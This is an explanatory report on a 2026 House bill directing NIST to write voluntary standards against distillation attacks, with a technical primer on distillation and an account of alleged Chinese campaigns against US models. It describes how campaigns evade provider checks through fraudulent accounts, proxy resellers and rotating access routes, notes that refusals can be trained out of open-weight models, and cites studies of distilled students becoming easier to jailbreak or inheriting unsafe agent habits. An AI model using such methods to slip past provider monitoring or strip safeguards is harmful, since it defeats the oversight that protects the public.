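# The AI Cyber Defense Act and its proposed federal standards against distillation attacks

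## What the bill proposes and where it stands

The AI Cyber Defense Act is a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that aims to protect American artificial intelligence (AI) models from foreign copying and improve the use of AI in cyber defence. Reps. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it on 22 October 2026. Its two main provisions assign tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST would develop voluntary standards against *distillation attacks*, in which a foreign developer trains its model on the answers of an American one. It would also host an AI Cybersecurity Roundtable for government and industry to work out how to use AI to defend critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as water, power,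 finance and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Distillation and access to models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the answers that another model, the teacher, gives to a large number of questions. Developers routinely do this with their own models, because a small student can keep much of a large teacher's skill and costs far less to run. A distillation attack applies the same method to somebody else's model, against the owner's terms and usually through disguised access. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes campaigns that use hundreds of throwaway and resold accounts under false identities to send thousands, sometimes millions, of prompts.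 The US government, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of running such campaigns. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that six weeks before the bill appeared, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics.

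Whether a rival needs disguise depends on how the owner distributes the model. A model consists of parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The owner of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A *closed model* stays on servers that its owner controls. Customers use it through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Most of the leading American companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are closed.

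In a distillation attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to train another model, without stealing the original's weights. The owner already sells those answers, so there may be no break-in to detect. Individual requests from a customer collecting training data can look much like requests from a customer building a tutoring app.

The distinction between closed and open models also matters for safety. Companies that run closed models can use classifiers and monitors to detect and block misuse, according to an article on security cooperation between AI companies in the law and policy journal Just Security. Nobody can impose those checks on an open-weight model once an outsider is running it. A distilled copy does not reliably inherit a closed model's built-in safeguards along with its abilities, and if an open-weight model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, a little further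 training can remove the refusals. A successful attack may therefore produce a model with much of the original's ability but few of its safeguards, and if the developer then publishes the weights, no one can recall them.

### What NIST can and cannot compel

NIST publishes measurement methods, technical standards and guidance, but it has no power to license an AI company, inspect its servers or fine it for ignoring a publication. A voluntary standard becomes binding only when a contract, a rule or another law adopts it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Pentagon has frequently made compliance with NIST cybersecurity standards mandatory. The firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes security requirements for the AI it buys. A voluntary standard could therefore become a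 contract requirement for AI companies that sell to the military a few years after NIST publishes it.

NIST already has a unit for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and works on standards with their developers. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee's text gives the Secretary of Commerce 60 days from enactment to set it up as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Johnson mentions no role for the centre in the Harrigan–Whitesides bill, which assigns its tasks to NIST as a whole.

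In July 2026, before Harrigan and Whitesides proposed giving NIST this job, Maldonado (2026) called for NIST standards on detecting model extraction and limiting API abuse in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. Maldonado was commenting on a different bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and wanted Congress to stop large-scale copying without discouraging legitimate research.

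### The provisions in outline

Johnson's outlet, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, received the bill before its release and posted a copy on DocumentCloud. The file name includes the title "NIST Defensive AI Standards Act" and ends in the digits 10062026, which suggests that the sponsors had a final draft by 6 October and changed the title afterwards. Every provision described here comes from Johnson's reporting, not the bill's text, so the descriptions may leave out legally important qualifications.

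The bill would direct NIST to develop voluntary industry standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. Johnson adds that it would have to distinguish such attacks from the sharing and collaboration around open-weight and open-source models, which have helped to drive innovation. Making this distinction could easily take up much of the drafting, because the training step is the same in both cases. The cases differ in who gave permission and how the student model's developer got the answers.

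The bill also defines the "entities of concern" that the standards are meant to guard against. A foreign person or organisation can qualify because of where it is headquartered, because a company in one of the four countries directs it, or because NIST's director designates it. The power to designate is a little odd in a bill about voluntary guidance. Naming foreign companies as threats is closer to the work of the Commerce Department's export-control office than to anything NIST usually does.

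The AI Cybersecurity Roundtable would bring together governments and the AI industry at NIST to develop voluntary standards for the defensive use of AI in critical infrastructure. Harrigan told Johnson that he pictures frontier AI companies taking part along with software and hardware security experts, who would add independent views. He wants the group to produce an "off-the-shelf set of standards" that reflects current technology and threats. The Roundtable has little to do with distillation, since a rule about API accounts would not directly benefit an electricity company. The bill probably covers both subjects because it would address each by developing standards through NIST.

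Johnson mentions no deadline for either task, no required report to Congress, no funding and no end date, but the statutory text may contain some of these. Without a deadline, NIST could delay the standards in favour of its other AI work. It would also have to pay for the drafting and meetings from its existing budget if it received no new money. Even if the bill authorises money, Congress would still have to appropriate it in separate legislation.

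Johnson also describes no penalty, prohibition or duty to report. By his description, an American AI company that ignored the finished standards would break no law, and a foreign company that kept distilling would face no new sanction under this bill.

### Why the sponsors want it

Harrigan's case is mainly economic. He told Johnson that American companies spend heavily to hold a lead of six to twelve months. A rival, he said, can copy the results for "5 to 10% of the spend", save its money and try to leap ahead if the American market falters. Whitesides said in a statement to Johnson that every month that China and other adversaries cannot take American progress is another month to build safeguards.

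The article gives no source for Harrigan's figures, and the size of the lead is disputed. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by the large AI developers, testified that the lead had once been 12 to 18 months and that distillation attacks had helped cut it to between four and six. Meserole speaks for companies with an obvious interest in the matter. The two estimates barely overlap, and neither shows how much of the narrowing is due to distillation. Johnson also notes that the companies complaining of distillation face lawsuits themselves, from media organisations, artists and others who allege that American developers trained models on their work without permission or payment.

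The bill's two sponsors have worked together on other AI legislation. They introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presented that act as a response to AI companies' growing use of their own systems to run experiments and write code. In July 2026 Whitesides helped lead a bill on security cooperation between AI companies, which Harrigan cosponsored. The AI Cyber Defense Act is more modest than that bill, which, according to Whitesides' office, covers information-sharing through bodies such as CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, and agreements to delay or limit the release of high-risk models.

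### Where it stands

Harrigan and Whitesides introduced the bill on 22 October, according to a Harrigan news release carried by Targeted News Service. Johnson mentions no other sponsor, bill number, committee referral or Senate companion bill. No reports of a hearing or vote had appeared by early December.

House rules give the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology jurisdiction over NIST, so the bill would ordinarily go there. The committee approved H.R. 9363, the bill on NIST's AI centre, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That vote shows the committee is willing to move legislation about NIST and AI, but it is weak evidence about this bill's prospects because H.R. 9363 had a sponsor on the committee, Rep. Jay Obernolte, and several more months to advance.

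AI bills have not advanced far after committee approval in this Congress. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump.

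The Harrigan–Whitesides bill should meet less resistance than the measures that stalled in September, because those would have bound American companies, whereas this one would give them voluntary guidance and treat foreign actors as the threat. In December, however, the parties were at odds over AI regulation. House Democrats were signalling plans to investigate AI companies and write new rules after frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A bill about voluntary standards could pass as common ground, or members could overlook it. Whitesides gained a platform on 19 November, when he became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley,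 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

Time is the larger obstacle. The sponsors introduced the bill 73 days before the end of the 119th Congress, with a national election in between. In that time, the House and Senate would both have to pass it in identical form before it could go to the president. Congressional leaders sometimes get a small bill passed by adding it to a large one that has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation act, but no report links this bill to such legislation.

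When the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, every bill it has not passed lapses, along with any committee work. A member of the 120th Congress would have to reintroduce the proposal under a new number and could change the text. Lapsing is common and is little indication of a bill's merits; many laws were introduced in several Congresses before they passed.

### Another bill with the same name

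A different bill with the same title is likely to come up first in a search for the AI Cyber Defense Act. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced H.R. 10519 on 21 September 2026, a month before Harrigan and Whitesides used the title. Starks (2026) reported in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that Gottheimer's bill would set up a $100 million pilot programme at CISA to give critical infrastructure operators free access to frontier models. Starks describes no provisions on distillation and no task for NIST, and lists Reps. Don Bacon, Zach Nunn, Hillary Scholten and Greg Landsman as cosponsors.

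The overlap grew in November, when Whitesides, who sponsors one AI Cyber Defense Act, and Gottheimer, who wrote the other, introduced a third bill on much the same infrastructure. Their Cyber Resilience for Critical Infrastructure Act is meant to speed up patching at water systems, hospitals and utilities, and to help them isolate equipment that they cannot patch quickly, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried on 23 November. Until the Harrigan–Whitesides bill's number is in general use, its sponsors' names are the safest way to identify it.

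## How a model is trained on another model's answers

To distill a model, the student's developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them, trains the student on what remains and tests the result. A paying customer has enough access to the teacher for every step.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented every step of a small example. They gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems, and sent each one to a Google Gemini model through its API. The model returned a solution and a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with their tests, since a student could otherwise score well by memorising them. They also dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They then tried the questions on two smaller models,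 including the intended student, and discarded most of those that either model could already solve. They selected the final 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training it took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

When the researchers picked 1,000 examples at random, or took only the longest traces or the most varied questions, scores on a competition mathematics test were around 30% lower on average than with the filtered set. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the filtered 1,000. The filtered set worked well even though a grading model judged only 53.6% of its answers correct. The researchers kept the wrong answers because they mainly wanted to capture the reasoning process. They queried Gemini for all 59,029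 questions before choosing the 1,000.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. The original form of distillation used the full list of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed it for image and speech classifiers in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers also carry information. A classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A student model that matches these ratios learns how the teacher model generalises, which the label "BMW" alone would not convey.

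The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives option *i* the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The result is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that a sentence has three possible next words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is

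0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.18 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the KL divergence, which here means raising the first word's probability and lowering the other two. Hinton and colleagues wrote their formula with the related cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is about 0.99 in this example. It exceeds the KL divergence by 0.80, an amount that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either one trains the student the same way.

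A very confident teacher gives the wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. At T = 2, the example's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student uses the same temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards.

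The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's data. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

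### Training on text alone

A customer of a closed model rarely gets these probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling such models, assumes that GPT-5 and Claude return only text in practice. Some APIs also return scores for the leading candidates, typically the top 5 or 20. Even a full list might be hard to use, because models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their lists do not match.

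The student's developer can instead treat the teacher's text as the correct continuation and train on it by next-token prediction, as developers do with human writing. For each token in the teacher's answer, the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave that token. If the teacher in the example wrote the first word, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and training raises the 0.4. A single answer does not show that the teacher gave the second word a probability of 0.2. Over many samples, however, the teacher would write the first word about 70% of the time, and the average penalty would approach the 0.99 of the full calculation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) classes training on text as a special case of distillation that uses samples in place of the probabilities.

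Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, ran a controlled test of how much a customer loses by seeing only text. They trained a model with 600 million parameters on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy recovered 12% of the gain when trained on the teacher's scores for its leading candidates for the next token, 56% when trained on full probabilities, and 96% when trained on 2,000 written solutions.

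Written answers worked better because they included the teacher's worked solutions, whereas the students trained on probabilities saw them only for the questions. The gap was smaller for programming, where both kinds of probability data recovered about 45% of the gain and written answers recovered all of it. The teacher and student were tiny and began as the same model, which makes transfer easier than it would be between two companies' models. Still, the result suggests that an owner who hides the probabilities but keeps selling the text has not blocked the main method of distillation.

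### Reasoning traces and grades

Reasoning traces are especially useful to a student's developer. The final answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 contests. Each token can serve as a training target. In the standard procedure, the teacher solves problems whose answers the developer already has, and the developer keeps only the traces that end in the right answer. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, describes the threat of unauthorised copying as greatest for reasoning models because their traces are so useful for training. A model's owner can withhold the traces or show customers only summaries.

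A teacher can also grade answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes its own answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. A simple program can score a mathematics answer, but judging whether an essay is helpful usually takes a person or another model. DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, for this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on R1. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and the company trained a scoring model on 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. A developer could instead use somebody else's closed model to make the same comparisons, and the student would then learn from the teacher's judgements without copying its prose.

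Another approach trains a separate judge on the teacher's text. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a judge to distinguish them from the student's. The judge gave the student higher scores for answers that more closely resembled the teacher's, and the two continued training together. Before training, an open-weight student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 on a chat test graded by GPT-4o. Training on the answers alone raised its score to 50.6, and adding the judge raised it to 52.1, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. This is weaker evidence of parity than it seems, because the student started less than two points behind GPT-5-Chat, which means the test barely separated the two models even before training.

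### How much a student gains

In the best-known sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the students did no better than before on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. The largest student copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists, but its score on factual questions answerable from Wikipedia fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

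Narrow copying worked much better. When the team trained the same model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, its score rose to 27. The researchers concluded that this kind of training mostly draws out what a model already contains, and that a rival would need an enormous dataset or a better starting model to match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks.

Two experiments from January 2025 improved distillation's reputation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. For comparison, it trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The distilled model scored higher on every test. The table compares these results with those of the much smaller Gemini experiment. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, MATH-500 is a broader set of competition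 problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Source | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | Muennighoff and colleagues | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| The same model after 1,000 Gemini examples | Muennighoff and colleagues | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning, no teacher | *DeepSeek-R1* | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
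| Qwen2.5-32B after 800,000 examples | *DeepSeek-R1* | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | *DeepSeek-R1* | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the distilled model scored 57.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 40.2%. The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so small differences in its scores mean little. The student trained on 1,000 examples went from solving 8 problems to solving 15, and its Gemini teacher solved 18. The student's lead over the reinforcement-learning model is small enough to discount for this reason, but the 25-point lead of DeepSeek's distilled model is too large to dismiss.

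DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had the full traces and did not need to disguise what it was doing. Its comparison also omits the cost of developing R1, which a student model's developer avoids only because someone else has already paid it. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

These gains conflict with the 2023 finding less than they appear to. A thousand examples are far too few to teach mathematics, so the Gemini traces probably helped Qwen2.5 use skill it already had. Open-weight base models had improved a great deal since 2023, and the traces gave the student model a method to imitate, whereas chat transcripts had mostly offered a style. If so, distillation is most helpful to developers who already have a strong model of their own.

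### Agents

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands and editing files, as well as giving answers. Each training example for an agent is a trajectory, which consists of a task description followed by each action and its result, in the format that *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that a developer who filters out everything but clean successes may discard the examples that show how to notice a mistake and repair it.

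*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap way to produce trajectories. The researchers pointed a teacher at a random function in a codebase, told it vaguely that there was a bug, and recorded the change it made. The teacher then described the change as a request and tried to reproduce it from that request alone. The researchers kept the trajectory if the two versions shared enough lines, so they didn't need to run the code. A student with 32 billion parameters, trained only on these trajectories, solved 49.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. It solved 54.2% when it could work with longer inputs. Generating the data and training the student cost about $2,000 in total.

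The team estimates that reaching equal performance through reinforcement learning would cost 26 times as much. This comparison covers only the last stage of training. The team started from an existing model, and the $2,000 excludes the cost of building that model or the teacher. The ratio therefore does not by itself establish Harrigan's claim that a rival can copy American results for 5 to 10% of the cost.

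Other methods for agents need different kinds of access to the teacher. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), the student attempts a coding task and the teacher scores the tokens that the student wrote. The method worked even when a DeepSeek model taught GLM-4.5-Air, a model from another Chinese developer. However, it needs token scores, which an open-weight teacher provides and a closed one usually does not. *D-Skill* (2026) requires no training and leaves the student's weights unchanged. It compares how a teacher and a student handle the same tasks and condenses the lessons into written instructions, which the student loads when it works. The results were comparable to those of repeated training on the teacher's data, but a definition of distillation that mentions only training would not cover this method.

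### What transfers badly

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught less well than one with 32 billion. Very weak students gained little from R1's traces, and teachers from model families distant from the student's often gave worse results. A rival that copies the best American model may therefore not get the best results.

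The student's skills can also be uneven. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but lower on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A student seldom performs much better than its teacher. Shen and colleagues saw only modest exceptions, mainly when they trained a student on a single codebase. They expect that frontier developers, who have no stronger teacher, may need reinforcement learning.

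The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because those answers included its refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that 20.3% of the output from students of reasoning models on harmless prompts was toxic, against 17.7% for comparable models without the reasoning training, and 10.5% contained stereotypes, against 4.9%. The students also refused too many harmless requests.

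Even deliberate attempts to pass on safety can fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's safe refusals. The students became easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers) and worse at mathematics. When the data contained only the simplest refusals, two of the three became harder to jailbreak than before, so better filtering may solve part of the problem. But *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's unsafe habits could reach a student even after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. In one setting, this raised the student's rate of unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points, though results varied widely between training runs.

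A copy also does not include the monitoring that a company runs on its own service. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% when a keyword filter and a second model checked the conversations.

### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation produces a separate model, the student, which has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. It resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of task that the student's developer covered in the prompts. The developer must also supply a base model and pay for the training. By contrast, someone who steals a closed model's weights has the model itself, with all its abilities and any refusals it was trained to make, and needs only suitable hardware to run it.

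Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge can be thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the particular weights that implement it. Distillation is possible because another network can learn to approximate this mapping from enough examples. Encrypting the weights and guarding the servers therefore protects against theft of the weights but does little against distillation.

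Querying a model and stealing its weights can overlap slightly. In 2024, according to Nie and colleagues, researchers used ordinary API queries to work out the weights in the final layer of some commercial models, without a break-in. But this was only one layer of many, and a developer doesn't need it to distil a model.

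## What is known about distillation campaigns against US companies

The most detailed public account of distillation attacks is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not define "exchange", but it presumably means one prompt and its answer.

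MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, which concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, which covered similar skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's exchanges asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to produce versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Few ordinary customers would want such versions in bulk, so these requests are some of the better evidence that the accounts were collecting training data.

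Anthropic said it had identified all three developers "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the metadata in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

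Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a letter dated 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story published by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy human user could easily match that rate, so an owner that checked accounts one at a time could miss the whole campaign.

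OpenAI also accused Chinese developers early in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed China-based firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for large-scale attacks on their models. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in April that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented campaigns that used distributed networks of accounts to hide their origins. The similar reports from three competitors help corroborate one another, although all three would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

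### How the developers got access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers get around this through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

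The US government says developers also send requests through companies that offer many models behind a single interface and strip out information about the customer. It says some developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

Resale makes the reported volumes less certain. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed requests for training data with requests from unrelated customers, and Anthropic did not explain how it separated them when it counted exchanges. Chinese engineers also use American models for everyday work. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and review its own software, which may break Anthropic's access rules but is not distillation.

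### The government's accusations

In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new Fable model to develop its own K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access routes and avoid detection. According to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026), Kratsios gave no details of how the government had learned this.

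On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's fullest account of the campaigns, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

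The agencies gave details for each company:

- DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal, writing and agent skills for its V3 and R1 models.
- Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.
- Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering, customer service and image creation.
- MiniMax took reasoning traces and coding data from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, also in late 2025.
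- StepFun used Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model.
- Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as data from Claude Opus, by the middle of 2026.

The agencies went further than Anthropic in describing how much distillation mattered, calling it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can run a huge data-collection operation alongside an equally large research programme of its own. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this does not mean the government directed them.

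Anthropic, Kratsios and the three agencies have named only Chinese companies. They have not publicly accused any developer in Russia, Iran or North Korea, the other three countries the bill covers, or in Cuba, which the Commerce Department also lists as a foreign adversary. The April memorandum's word "principally" allows for attackers elsewhere, but the public case for including other countries currently rests on what they might do.

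### DeepSeek and the release dates

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models became public only later. But DeepSeek has since released updated versions under the same names, and the table matches each American model with the first DeepSeek version released after it.

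| American model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
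| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

If the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models, later versions explain most of the apparent anachronisms. But DeepSeek could not have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, as the stated period implies, because the first two were released in August and the third at the end of September. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or some of the models do not belong on the list.

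The lists show other signs of loose compilation. Moonshot's list counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though they are the same Google model. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so Moonshot could have used it without hiding its identity. Perhaps somebody copied the names from traffic records without checking them. These slips are a reason not to treat the lists as precise, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

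The dates matter most for the original R1, whose release convinced many people that China could match American reasoning models cheaply. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only listed models that DeepSeek could certainly have used to build it, and neither was a reasoning model. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the obvious American model to distill at the time. The agencies may have unpublished evidence about o1, but their list provides little evidence that DeepSeek built the first R1 by copying the reasoning of American models.

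### What outsiders can check

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies published the request logs, account records or metadata behind their accusations, so outsiders have to trust them on who controlled the accounts and how many exchanges took place. Anthropic did publish an approximate example of a repeated prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. It conceded that such a prompt may look harmless alone and becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern outsiders cannot check without the unpublished records.

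There is better public evidence that Chinese researchers train models on answers from American models, because the researchers have described doing it. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), published on 17 November, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

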